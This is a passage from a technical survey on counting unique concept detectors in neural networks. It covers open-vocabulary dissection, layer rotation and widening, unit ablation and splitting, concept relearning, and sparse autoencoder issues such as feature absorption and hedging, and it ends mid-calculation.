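*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* uses an open-vocabulary segmentation model to draw the masks. The model takes an image and any list of names, and assigns each pixel the name that fits it best. La Rosa and Gilpin then use these masks to find the best formula of up to three concepts for each of five activation ranges, as they did in earlier work with human masks.

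In principle, this solves the rocking-chair problem. A researcher adds "rocking chair" and "folding chair" to the list, and the model divides the chair pixels between them. If the division is accurate, the two units get different labels without anyone outlining a chair. La Rosa and Gilpin describe a similar case, a unit that seemed to respond to shop fronts. The original list had no word for these, so the search chose "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093. After they added names for shops and shop windows, the formula included the new concepts and its IoU rose. A badly chosen addition does little harm to that unit's label, because the search does not select a concept that fits worse than the existing ones.

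La Rosa and Gilpin compared the machine's masks with human ones by labelling all 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene-recognition ResNet18. They used the same ADE20K images and concept names for both kinds of mask.

| Activation range | Average IoU, human masks | Average IoU, machine masks | Concepts in common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (lowest) | 0.219 | 0.212 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 91% |
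| 3 | 0.102 | 0.105 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 70% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.070 | 0.079 | 56% |

The machine's masks seem to work about as well as the human ones. But each column measures how well the units match that column's masks, so the higher score in the top range doesn't prove that the machine's labels are more accurate. The units and the segmentation model are both neural networks and may confuse the same things, which would raise the IoU. Four other segmentation models gave averages between 0.064 and 0.082 in the top range, so the choice of model affects the score at least as much as the choice between human and machine masks.

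The results were worse with Pascal VOC, a dataset with labels for only 20 kinds of object. In a sample of 50 units, the average IoU in the top range was 0.051 with the model's masks and 0.077 with human ones. The model has to label every pixel, so with such a short list it probably mislabelled many things. La Rosa and Gilpin recommend adding "background" or "other" to the list, but this helps only if the model learned to use such labels in training.

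### Where human and machine masks disagree

Agreement is lowest in the top range, which tends to contain the most specific detectors. Agreement in the lower ranges means less, because many labels there are defaults.

Some disagreements are mistakes by the segmentation model, which often labelled upright tanks as arcade machines. More often the two labels name similar things. One unit is a "CD player" detector according to the human masks and a "video player" detector according to the model's, and probably detects media players in general. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that differences in the level of detail affect 12 percent of the concepts. For 4 percent, WordNet has a broader term that covers both names. The other 8 percent are pairs such as "mountain" and "hill" that occur together in more than three quarters of the images concerned. A further 17 percent involve concepts that occur together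 in over half of the images, and 19 percent involve concepts that rarely or never do. In these last two groups, the list often has no name for what the unit detects, such as a visual pattern, so each search returns a different substitute.

La Rosa and Gilpin also recruited 100 people to judge the labels for the top range and discarded three suspiciously fast responses. Participants rated how many of a label's concepts were present in the activated regions, how many had the right level of detail, and how many were relevant to the network's task, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all). The study included a ResNet50 that identifies bird species, for which no suitable human masks were available. For comparison, the team used a segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary, trained on COCO's everyday photographs.

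| Network | Source of masks | Present | Right detail | Relevant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scenes | Human | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Scenes | Fixed vocabulary | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Scenes | Open vocabulary | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Birds | Human, on ADE20K images | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Birds | Fixed vocabulary | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Birds | Open vocabulary | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

For the scene network, the difference between human and open-vocabulary masks was not statistically significant. For the bird network, the open-vocabulary labels were much more relevant, because La Rosa and Gilpin could list species, colours and parts of birds.

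The fixed-vocabulary model included "bird" in every label. Every image in the dataset shows a bird, so the model scored high for presence, but its labels were almost entirely redundant. The bird network has to distinguish many species, and a vocabulary with only one word for them makes its units look alike.

The human masks exist only for ADE20K's scenes, so the team had to show the bird network pictures of rooms and streets. One unit matched "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328, about eight times the usual cut-off, although the network's task doesn't involve pool tables. Even a high IoU is weak evidence that a concept plays a role in the network if the probing images are very different from the training images.

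Open vocabularies have practical limits too. The model computes a score for every name at every pixel, and memory runs out long before a list reaches 10,000 words. Each pixel also gets only one name from a list, so a cat can't be labelled both "cat" and "animal" if the two names share a list. La Rosa and Gilpin therefore put broad and narrow concepts on separate lists. Adding a name can also alter the masks of other concepts, so if the count changes, the altered masks may be part of the reason.

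### Synonyms in a long list

A long list of labels contains many synonyms, so near copies of a unit can get different labels, as they can with long formulas. If the list includes both "sofa" and "couch", one copy may get the first label and the other the second, which makes them look like different units. Coarse labels cause the opposite error, making different units look like duplicates.

Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, measured this kind of redundancy. Their method, GRACE, doesn't label single units. It takes the whole image vector produced by a model such as CLIP and describes it as a mixture of named concepts. It starts from the similarity between the image and every name in the vocabulary. Synonyms all score highly together, so too many concepts appear to be present. A calibration step reduces the scores:

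α̃ = α ⊙ H(z)

Here z is the image vector, α lists its similarities to the names, and H is a small trained network that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each name. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry.

The team sorted a vocabulary of 15,000 concepts from web captions into 120 clusters of related meaning. One cluster contains "kitchen", "kitchen design", "small kitchen" and "kitchen pantry". For each class of images, they then took the 25 concepts with the highest weights and counted how many clusters they came from. The median was 16 clusters with calibration and 9 without, so the top 25 had almost three concepts per cluster without calibration. These figures probably exaggerate the redundancy, because a typical cluster has about 110 members and some of them, such as "kitchen" and "kitchen pantry", are not synonyms.

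Shortening the vocabulary is a simple remedy, but it loses information. Peirone and colleagues reduced a list of 2,139 concepts to 343 that preserved 90 percent of the variation in the concept names' vectors. With the shorter list, the correlation between the method's and people's judgements of how similar two videos are fell from 0.56 to 0.51. With only 79 concepts, it fell to 0.42. Most of the names are therefore largely redundant, but some of the distinctions between them are useful.

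Taxonomies help only partly. La Rosa and Gilpin reduced ADE20K's 150 concepts to 101 by merging the names on which human and machine masks disagreed. They could not merge "cushion" and "pillow" this way because WordNet doesn't connect them suitably.

It is safer to group similar labels before counting them, as Describe-and-Dissect does, or to compare the units' images instead of words, as SemanticLens does. Both approaches need a cut-off for how similar two concepts must be to count as the same. One should at least report how the count changes with that cut-off, since raising it will mean that more synonyms count as separate detectors.

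### What human labels are still needed

All of these methods can work without new masks. They meet the stricter condition of a fixed list of concepts only if one gives up their main advantage, a longer vocabulary. Like CLIP-Dissect, the others still depend on human captions, masks or lists of objects. Annotators produced these earlier for another purpose, so little extra work is needed, but the annotators' choices still affect the labels.

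Mistakes and odd associations also carry over. In GRACE's vocabulary, which comes from captions, "casio g" is a top concept for digital watches, but also for cassette players and oscilloscopes. "Tokyo" is the top concept for rickshaws. A unit that responds to digital displays could likewise get the name of a watch brand, and so could several units that respond to different kinds of display.

Longer lists also can't remove the limit that applied to pixels with identical human labels, though the limit now depends on what CLIP can distinguish. If CLIP gives two images the same vector, every word fits both equally well, so CLIP-Dissect must give the same label to two units that differ only in which of the two images they rank higher. For everyday objects, CLIP distinguishes far more than Broden's 1,197 concepts, but two units that respond to different kinds of galaxy in telescope images might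 still get the same word. Separating them would take a model that has learned the difference.

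## What happens when the network itself is changed

Researchers can keep Broden's labels fixed and change the network by rotating its axes, widening a layer, training it differently, or removing or splitting units.

### Rotating the axes

Zhou and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the 256 units in conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, by a random rotation matrix. Each new unit was a weighted mixture of all 256 old ones, with weights typically about 1/16. The number of unique detectors fell by 80 percent. They also tried partial rotations, and the smaller the rotation, the less the number fell.

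The experiment tests two hypotheses. If concepts appear in most directions of a layer, random mixtures of units should match about as many concepts as the units do. If training lines concepts up with individual units, rotating the layer should destroy the match. The result supports the second hypothesis. Repeated rotations of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, also lowered the number of concepts matched.

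A rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it. Call the layer's output f(x) and the rest of the network g, so that the original network computes g(f(x)). The rotated layer outputs r = Qf(x). Multiplying r by Qᵀ, the inverse of Q, gives back exactly the same result:

g(Qᵀr) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

Ordinary training can also work with the rotated axes. The team froze the lower layers of an AlexNet, reset the three layers above them to random weights, and retrained those three on 365 scene classes. Accuracy reached 51.9 percent with the original axes and 51.7 percent with rotated ones.

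An invented example with two units shows where the detectors go. Unit d responds to dogs and unit c to cars. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives

r₁ = (d + c)/√2 and r₂ = (d − c)/√2

Suppose dogs and cars cover 50,000 pixels each, and the dog detector d is active on 50,000 pixels, 30,000 of them on dogs. Its IoU for "dog" is 0.43. The mixture r₁ is also active on 50,000 pixels, but 15,000 of them are on dogs and 15,000 on cars, so its IoU for "dog" is 0.18. When the mixture contains 256 units, many more concepts share its active area, and most scores can easily fall below 0.04. The dog detector still exists as the direction (r₁ + r₂)/√2, which equals d and therefore has the same IoU of 0.43.

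The number of unique detectors therefore depends on how well concepts line up with the axes being tested. It can fall by four fifths even when the layers above still receive the same information.

A suitable change of axes can also reveal structure that is not visible in single neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for subspaces (sets of directions) that carry separate functions. Removing subspaces let them separate content from style in vision models and syntax from semantics in language models, even though these functions shared many neurons.

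### Widening a layer

The number of units in a layer limits how many unique detectors it can have, so widening the layer raises that limit. Zhou and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, tripled conv5 from 256 to 768 units and connected the average of each channel directly to the scene classes. The changed network had many more unique detectors than the standard AlexNet, and its accuracy was within about half a percentage point. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, did not add significantly more detectors.

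The gain at 768 units may not be entirely due to width, because the standard AlexNet still had its fully connected layers. A 256-unit version of the new design would have been a better control. The plateau is easier to interpret, since only the width of conv5 changed. If the number of unique detectors stays the same while the number of units doubles, the number of unique detectors per unit halves.

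The team suggests that AlexNet may be unable to separate any more concepts, or that scene recognition may not need any more. Accuracy hardly changed with width, which fits both explanations. Comparing AlexNet with ResNet could help decide between them. ResNet's last layer has 2,048 units, like the widened AlexNet's, and ResNet has more unique detectors than the standard AlexNet on the same task. If it also has more unique detectors than the widened AlexNet, scene recognition can use more concepts than AlexNet learned, and AlexNet's limited capacity becomes the better explanation.

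The number of unique detectors may also level off because the usable labels have run out, while the network is still learning new distinctions. Even ResNet matches only about a quarter of Broden's concepts, but some labels are of little use for classifying scenes, and others are too rare to pass the cut-off easily. Once the other labels have detectors, a new unit for a particular kind of chair can only be counted as another "chair" detector or match no label.

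Work on redundancy suggests that a short vocabulary of labels is not the only reason the detector count levels off in wider networks. Casper and colleagues compared AlexNets that differed only in width and starting weights. The wider ones developed units that could be removed harmlessly and units that were linear combinations of others, so a thinner network could approximate them well. Finding this redundancy requires no concept labels, so a short vocabulary cannot explain it. At least some of the extra units in a very wide layer are probably idle or redundant. To find out how many are neither, one could relabel the 768-, 1,024- and 2,048-unit networks with a much longer list of concepts and merge the synonyms. If the count still levelled off at the same width, the vocabulary would not be the cause.

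### Dropout, batch normalisation and the training task

The effect of dropout depends on the layer it is applied to. The standard AlexNet uses it in the fully connected layers, after conv5. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network without dropout, conv5 had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, and accuracy fell from 50.0 to 49.2 percent. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) applied dropout to conv5 itself, switching off half of its channels in each training batch. This greatly reduced the number of interpretable units there and lowered accuracy by two percentage points. Dropout in conv5 favours weights that still work when any given unit is missing, so information about each class spreads over many units.

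Batch normalisation improved accuracy slightly, to 50.5 percent, but significantly reduced the number of detectors. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it lets the network rotate its axes more easily during training, which would have much the same effect as their random rotations. If so, the missing detectors should still exist as directions. One could check this by learning weighted combinations of units in the batch-normalised layer, as Fong and Vedaldi did in other networks.

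Retraining a network on a new task can make duplicate detectors respond to different concepts. When the team trained an object-recognition AlexNet further on scenes, 139 of its 256 conv5 units kept their concepts. Two units that had both detected dogs became detectors of horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures and corrals. The number of unique object detectors first fell and then rose, while in a network retrained from scenes to objects it slowly declined. Most of the 117 units that changed in the first network switched to a concept that looked similar, 47 to one with a similar shape and 31 to one with a similar texture.

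Retraining on scenes added no concept masks or names to Broden, so it meets the fixed-vocabulary condition, but it required a human scene label for every training image. Captions can also provide supervision. A ResNet18 trained from scratch to caption photographs developed many object detectors without being given outlines of the objects.

Networks with more unique object detectors also tended to be more accurate on three other image collections, but this doesn't mean that adding detectors improves accuracy. Supervised and self-supervised networks form two separate clusters in the team's plots, so training with human labels may have raised both the detector count and accuracy. The rotation experiment also shows that the count can drop sharply with almost no effect on accuracy.

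### Penalising overlapping filters

Training can also discourage duplicates directly. In *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019) added a penalty for filters that are not orthogonal to one another. Two filters are orthogonal if multiplying their weights position by position and adding the products gives zero. Earlier methods imposed this only on filters in the same position, which isn't enough in a convolutional layer because every filter slides across the image.

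Take two one-dimensional filters, A = (1, 0, 0) and B = (0, 0, 1). They are orthogonal in the same position, but if B is shifted two places they coincide. The activation map of one is just a shifted copy of the other's. Wang and colleagues therefore compare every pair of filters at every shift where they overlap:

Z = Conv(K, K)

L = L_task + λ ‖Z − I‖²

K contains all the filters in the layer, and Z contains the results of all the comparisons. The target I is 1 where a filter is compared with itself without a shift and 0 everywhere else. The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared differences. L_task is the usual training loss, and λ, set to 0.01 for ImageNet, is the weight of the penalty.

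The penalty lowered the error of a ResNet34 on ImageNet from 26.70 to 25.87 percent. Each pass through the training data took 9 percent longer, but the finished network was as fast as before. Dissection with Broden gave these counts:

| Layer | Standard ResNet34 | With the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| conv2 | 6 | 6 |
| conv3 | 13 | 14 |
| conv4 | 47 | 57 |
| conv5 | 346 | 365 |

Wang and colleagues call these "unique detectors", but they count every channel that reaches an IoU of 0.04, so several of the 365 may share a label. In this report's terms, they are total detectors. The total over the four layers rose from 412 to 442, about 7 percent. The table doesn't show whether the number of different concepts also rose. The detectors were spread more evenly over Broden's six categories, which is weak evidence that it did.

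The penalty is also unlikely to remove all label redundancy, because it mainly discourages filters that compute the same thing. Filters for dogs' ears and snouts can be orthogonal and still share the label "dog".

### Removing units

Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed units one at a time from networks including an AlexNet trained on 365 scene classes. Removing a conv5 unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the conv5 units, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

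Picking the worst of 365 classes will always turn up some large losses by chance, so it is important to compare deleting a unit with deleting a random direction. To do this, the team rotated the layer, deleted one of the new axes and rotated the layer back. The worst losses were smaller than those from deleting a real unit, so the network's own axes matter for individual classes as well as for labelling. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found units that mattered mainly to specific classes, along with others that mattered to most classes or to none.

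A small loss in overall accuracy is poor evidence that a unit has a backup. Removing the bed unit lowers overall accuracy only slightly, but no other unit could fully replace it in recognizing youth hostels.

A unit's concept scores help predict which class its removal will harm most. The team trained a simple classifier on the scores of conv5 units from three AlexNets, then tested it on units from two others. It predicted the correct class, out of 365, in 38.67 percent of cases. Units with similar concept scores therefore often matter to the same class, though one can't necessarily replace the other.

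To see what groups of units do, the team removed units one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered that accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. Bau and colleagues found a similar effect in VGG-16, where removing the 20 units most important to a scene, out of 512, reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0 percent on average, close to chance in their test. Freiesleben expects that removing all 37 airplane units from ResNet would do little harm. These results make that less likely, although the units were chosen for their importance and not because they shared a label.

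None of these tests directly measures whether two units back each other up. For that, one has to remove them separately and together:

interaction = loss(both) − loss(first) − loss(second)

If removing either of two dog units lowers the score by 1 point and removing both lowers it by 30, the interaction is 28 points, and each unit can largely substitute for the other. If removing both lowers it by 2 points, the interaction is zero. The step-by-step search can miss units that back each other up, because removing the first of two perfect backups does no harm, so the search may not select it and may never reach the second. Applying the pair test to units with the same label would most directly show how many duplicates are functionally redundant.

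### Regrowing a removed concept

A network can also recover a lost concept if it is retrained. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied small language models that had learned to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked all of a model's neurons by how differently the neurons responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and then retrained the model. The table gives F1 scores for finding names of all kinds.

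| | DistilBERT, place-name neurons removed | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons removed | DistilGPT2, random neurons removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before removal | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After removal | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 rounds of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 rounds | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT almost completely lost the ability and regained most of it within two passes through the training data. Its last layer had the most neurons that responded strongly to place names before the removal, but after retraining an earlier layer had the most. Neurons that took over the concept tended to have responded to something similar before, though Lo and colleagues caution that the relationship is loose. One had responded most strongly to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After eight rounds it still responded to those, but more strongly to "Maltese"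 and "Malaysian".

DistilBERT scored 0.034 before retraining, so the remaining half of its neurons could not do the task with their existing weights. Retraining gave them new weights, using the same human-labelled text that had first taught the model to recognise names. The recovery therefore shows that other neurons can learn the concept, which is a weaker claim than functional redundancy because it doesn't require the model to have had backups already.

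In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did more damage than removing those ranked highest for place names, so the ranking did not pick out the neurons this model needed most. Lo and colleagues regard rapid recovery as specific to removing concept neurons. But the model also recovered from random removal, though more slowly, so retraining may simply repair most kinds of damage.

The mixed neurons are the most interesting outcome for counting detectors, because a neuron that acquires a second concept still gets only one label. Removing neurons and retraining the network can therefore leave it performing almost as well as before, but with fewer unique detectors.

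### Splitting one unit into several

Researchers can also split polysemantic units. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) identifies channels that respond to unrelated concepts and replaces each one with several channels that each respond to a single concept. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) say that this method needs supervision and present one that works without labels.

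DUNE starts with the image patches that activate a unit most strongly. For each patch it calculates how much every unit in the previous layer contributed:

c = W ⊙ q

Here q contains the previous layer's activations, and W contains the weights that connect them to the unit. If the unit responds to both dogs and violins, dog patches should activate it through different inputs than violin patches do. A clustering algorithm groups the patches by their inputs' contributions and determines the number of groups, each of which becomes a subunit.

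DUNE then divides the original weights. An input that contributes clearly more to one group than to the others goes to that group's subunit, and an input without a clear preference is shared equally. (An input can also go to several subunits if they stand out together.) In an invented example:

| Input | Original weight | "Dog" subunit | "Violin" subunit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fur | 2 | 2 | 0 |
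| Strings | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Indoor light | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a dog indoors, with fur and indoor light each at strength 1, the original unit outputs 3. The dog subunit outputs 2.5 and the violin subunit 0.5, which add up to 3. The sums match for any input because the weights in each row add up to the original weight. DUNE adds the subunits' outputs before the next layer, so the network's output stays the same.

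Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE on DINOv2, a vision transformer. Splitting the units changed ImageNet accuracy only from 84.3 to 84.29 percent. A score for how similar a unit's most activating images are to one another rose from 36.2 to 64.9. The best sparse autoencoder in the comparison scored 56.9 and reduced accuracy to 82.9 percent. The subunits can also be used to change a model's behaviour. In a captioning model, suppressing subunits associated with a cake could remove the cake from a caption while keeping most of the rest.

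*MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) splits the features of QPM, a more restricted classifier. QPM's last layer has relatively few features, and each class depends on at most about five of them. Many classes therefore share a feature, which may respond to different concepts in different classes. For each correctly classified training image from these classes, MonoQPM records how much of each earlier channel is active. It reduces each image's record to a single number, chosen to separate the classes as much as possible, and then clusters the numbers. A statistical criterion that penalises extra clusters determines how many concepts the feature contains.

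MonoQPM requires a class label for every image, but no concept labels. With a ResNet-50, it found an average of 2.4 concepts per feature in a dataset of cars and 4.9 in ImageNet. In networks trained on a mixture of bird and car photographs, some features responded to both. MonoQPM separated the bird classes from the car classes perfectly without being told which were which, though this is a fairly easy test because birds and cars are very different. Its effect on the classifier's predictions is stronger evidence. Splitting the features leaves the top prediction unchanged by design, but removes some of the support that mixed features give to wrong classes. After the split, a list of candidate classes on ImageNet could be a third shorter and still include the right one 88 percent of the time.

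Splitting needs no new masks or names and raises the limit set by the number of units, but it can also create duplicates. Suppose one unit responds to dogs and violins and is labelled "violin", while another responds to dogs and the sea and is labelled "sea". Splitting both gives a violin detector, a sea detector and two dog detectors, so the number of unique detectors rises from two to three. Both methods can create duplicates because they split each unit or feature separately. Bağcı and colleagues suggest removing subunits that are strongly correlated with others, but the remaining subunits would no longer add up to the original units.

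## Detectors learned from unlabelled activations

Splitting units one at a time can produce several copies of the same detector. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions for a whole layer at once, without labels. Each direction, or latent, is a candidate detector. The researcher chooses the number of latents, so the number of units no longer limits the number of detectors. But a larger dictionary doesn't necessarily contain more concepts.

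### How a sparse autoencoder works

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) tried the method on a one-layer language model. A language model's neurons are usually taken to be the hidden units of its MLPs, the blocks in each transformer layer that process each token separately. This model had 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team suspected that the cause was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

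The autoencoder looks for these combinations in two steps. For a list of activations x, the encoder computes the activation f_i of each latent:

f_i = ReLU(w_i · (x − b) + c_i)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and training sets the weights w_i and the offsets b and c_i. The decoder then adds up the latents' directions d_i, which all have length 1, to reconstruct the original activations:

x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i d_i

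Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second penalises latent activity, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each input from few latents. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

In an invented example, a layer has two units and the dictionary has three latents: "dog" with direction (1, 0), "car" with (0, 1) and "violin" with (0.6, 0.8). If the units output (3, 0), the "dog" latent alone reconstructs them. If they output (3, 4), the autoencoder can use 3 of "dog" and 4 of "car", or 5 of "violin". Both reconstructions are exact, but the activations sum to 7 with the first and 5 with the second, so the loss is lower with "violin". Two units can therefore represent three concepts. However, an image with both a dog and a car could look like a violin, so the method works only if such combinations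 are rare.

Some newer autoencoders replace the sparsity penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest activations for each input, and a Batch TopK autoencoder keeps an average of k per input over a batch.

The autoencoder is trained to reproduce the activations themselves, so any text or image fed through the network provides training data. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion recorded activations to train dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons. A dictionary of M latents for N neurons has about 2MN weights, or roughly half a million for the smallest and 134 million for the largest. In practice, dictionary size is limited by compute and by "dead" latents, which stop activating during training. The team revived dead latents by periodically resetting them to match inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly.

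Learning detectors from unlabelled activations removes N from the limit min(N, V) on the number of unique detectors. V, the number of concepts on the list, still limits that number once someone names the latents, unless a language model writes the names freely.

### Splitting, absorption and hedging

The loss rewards accurate reconstruction and few active latents. Neither term rewards having exactly one latent for each concept.

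Feature splitting occurs when several narrow latents replace a broad one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. The language model may still use the broad category.

The arithmetic of the violin example explains why. Suppose a comma's activation has a component of size 3 for punctuation in general and a component of size 4, at right angles to the first, for commas in particular. Using two latents would give a sparsity penalty of 3 + 4 = 7. A single "comma" latent that points along the sum reconstructs the activation just as well with a penalty of 5. If the dictionary has room for a separate latent for each punctuation mark, the general one becomes unnecessary.

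Absorption is a partial version of this. The broad latent survives, but it stops activating on inputs where a narrower latent now represents the same feature. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent for words starting with S that fails to activate on "short" and "small". In another invented example, 100 tokens start with S, and each has a component of size 3 for that letter. Ten of them are the word "short", which also has a component of size 4 for its meaning.

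| | Separate latents | "Short" absorbs the letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens that activate "starts with S" | 100 | 90 |
| Activation of the "short" latent | 4 | 5 |
| Sum of all activations | 340 | 320 |

Both versions reconstruct the tokens exactly, but the version with the gaps has a lower sparsity penalty. A fixed limit on the number of active latents also favours that version, because it represents "short" with one active latent instead of two.

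Splitting makes the number of unique detectors depend on the vocabulary again. With the same network and autoencoder, the latents for commas, full stops and question marks share one label if the vocabulary only has "punctuation", but count as three unique detectors if it has a label for each mark. Absorption also distorts the scores. An otherwise perfect "animal" latent that does not fire on dogs, because a "dog" latent has absorbed them, has an IoU of 0.6 if dogs make up 40 percent of the animal area.

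Hedging occurs when a dictionary is too small. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes how an autoencoder with fewer latents than the network has features tends to mix correlated features into one latent. Suppose a dictionary has room for a single latent, and that half the inputs show a dog without a lead, with activations (1, 0), while the other half show a dog on a lead, with activations (1, 1). A pure "dog" latent in the direction (1, 0) misses the lead and has an average squared error of 0.50. The best direction is about (0.85, 0.53), with an error of 0.19. The reconstruction term therefore mixes some of the lead feature into the dog latent.

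A larger dictionary has room for a separate "lead" latent, which removes the hedging, but it also has room for latents for individual breeds, which makes splitting and absorption more likely. No single size avoids all three problems, because some concepts are common and broad while others are rare and narrow.

### Larger dictionaries and repeated runs

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested what a larger dictionary adds by moving latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one (*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*). Some latents improved the reconstruction when added, so they contained information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Others could only replace latents that already did much the same thing. Martin-Linares and Ling, who cite this work, say that as dictionaries grow, many of the latents are only more selective versions of existing ones.

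Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the first one's latent directions. It often broke a latent down into more general parts. A latent for Einstein, for example, became a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". An Einstein detector would add one to any count of unique detectors, although the dictionary may already cover all its parts. Whether it is a new concept depends on what one wants to count. People have a concept of Einstein, but the network may have built it from parts that it also uses elsewhere.

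Repeated training runs are a harder test, because only the autoencoder's random starting weights change. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only about 30 percent of the latents were shared between runs in a dictionary of 131,000 for one layer of Llama 3 8B. If every unshared latent were a new detector, two runs together would provide about 223,000 detectors for that layer, and a third run would add more, even though the network itself had not changed.

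The other 70 percent may still be meaningful. One run may divide dogs by breed and another by pose, and both sets of latents would then describe real differences between dogs. But the division would depend on the run's starting weights as well as on the network. By contrast, retraining the whole of AlexNet from new starting weights gave similar numbers of detectors among its units each time. That result compared only counts, however, and Paulo and Belrose matched individual latents, which is a much more demanding test.

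According to Martin-Linares and Ling, larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but their performance on practical tasks often levels off or falls. Some of the extra capacity therefore goes into rearranging information in ways that lower the training loss but don't help with those tasks.

### Latents from networks that have learned nothing

Even a latent with a clear description may reveal nothing about what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies of the same models. Some copies had entirely random weights, while others kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens) and had random weights everywhere else.

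They then used a language model to describe 100 latents from each autoencoder. To test each description, they gave it to a language model along with passages in which some tokens were marked, and used the model to classify whether the marks showed where the latent was active. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in their one-layer model.

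The test does work, because scores fell close to chance in a control where Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. The control also suggests why the random networks score so well. A random network still receives the same vector whenever the same word occurs, and its activations preserve enough of that vector to identify the word. An autoencoder can then learn a latent that is active only on "short", and a description such as "the word short" predicts its activations perfectly.

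To tell trained networks from random ones, the team measured how widely each latent's activations spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in random models.

The randomised control matters even more when counting unique detectors. La Rosa and colleagues found the same few colour labels repeated in untrained image networks, so a high number of different labels seemed to be a sign of learning. But a random language model could also have a very large number of unique detectors, with little label redundancy, if its latents were tied to single words, because there are tens of thousands of words that can each supply a label. A trained model's count is therefore evidence about training only if it exceeds the count for a randomised copy.

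The problem extends beyond random networks. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish, and recommends testing every explanation against an explicit alternative, much as statisticians do.

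### Nested dictionaries, trees and consistency

Researchers have changed the training of autoencoders in several ways to reduce splitting and absorption. The Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the Russian dolls, contains dictionaries of increasing size inside one another. Its loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all of them:

L = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction that uses only the first m latents. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the full dictionary had 65,536 latents and the smallest had 2,048. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct every input without the other latents, so its latents need to be broad.

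The word "short" shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the small dictionary contains the latent "starts with S" but not the latent "short". If "starts with S" activates, the small dictionary misses only the component of size 4, for a squared error of 4² = 16. If "short" has absorbed the first-letter feature, "starts with S" doesn't activate and the small dictionary misses both components, for a squared error of 3² + 4² = 25. Training therefore penalises gaps in the broad latent. The smallest dictionary will probably still hedge, because it has to cover many features with few latents.

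Jin and colleagues' own method, C2R, adds a penalty that looks at a whole batch of inputs together:

L_C2R = (1/M) Σ_i ρ_i² (‖Z_i‖ + ‖Z_j‖)

Z_i lists latent i's activations over the batch, and j is the latent whose direction is most similar to that of i. The factor ρ_i is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if it is negative. Latents at right angles to all others are therefore free of the penalty. The double bars mean the square root of the summed squares. In the "short" example, the two lengths add up to

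√(100 · 3²) + √(10 · 4²) = 42.6 with separate latents

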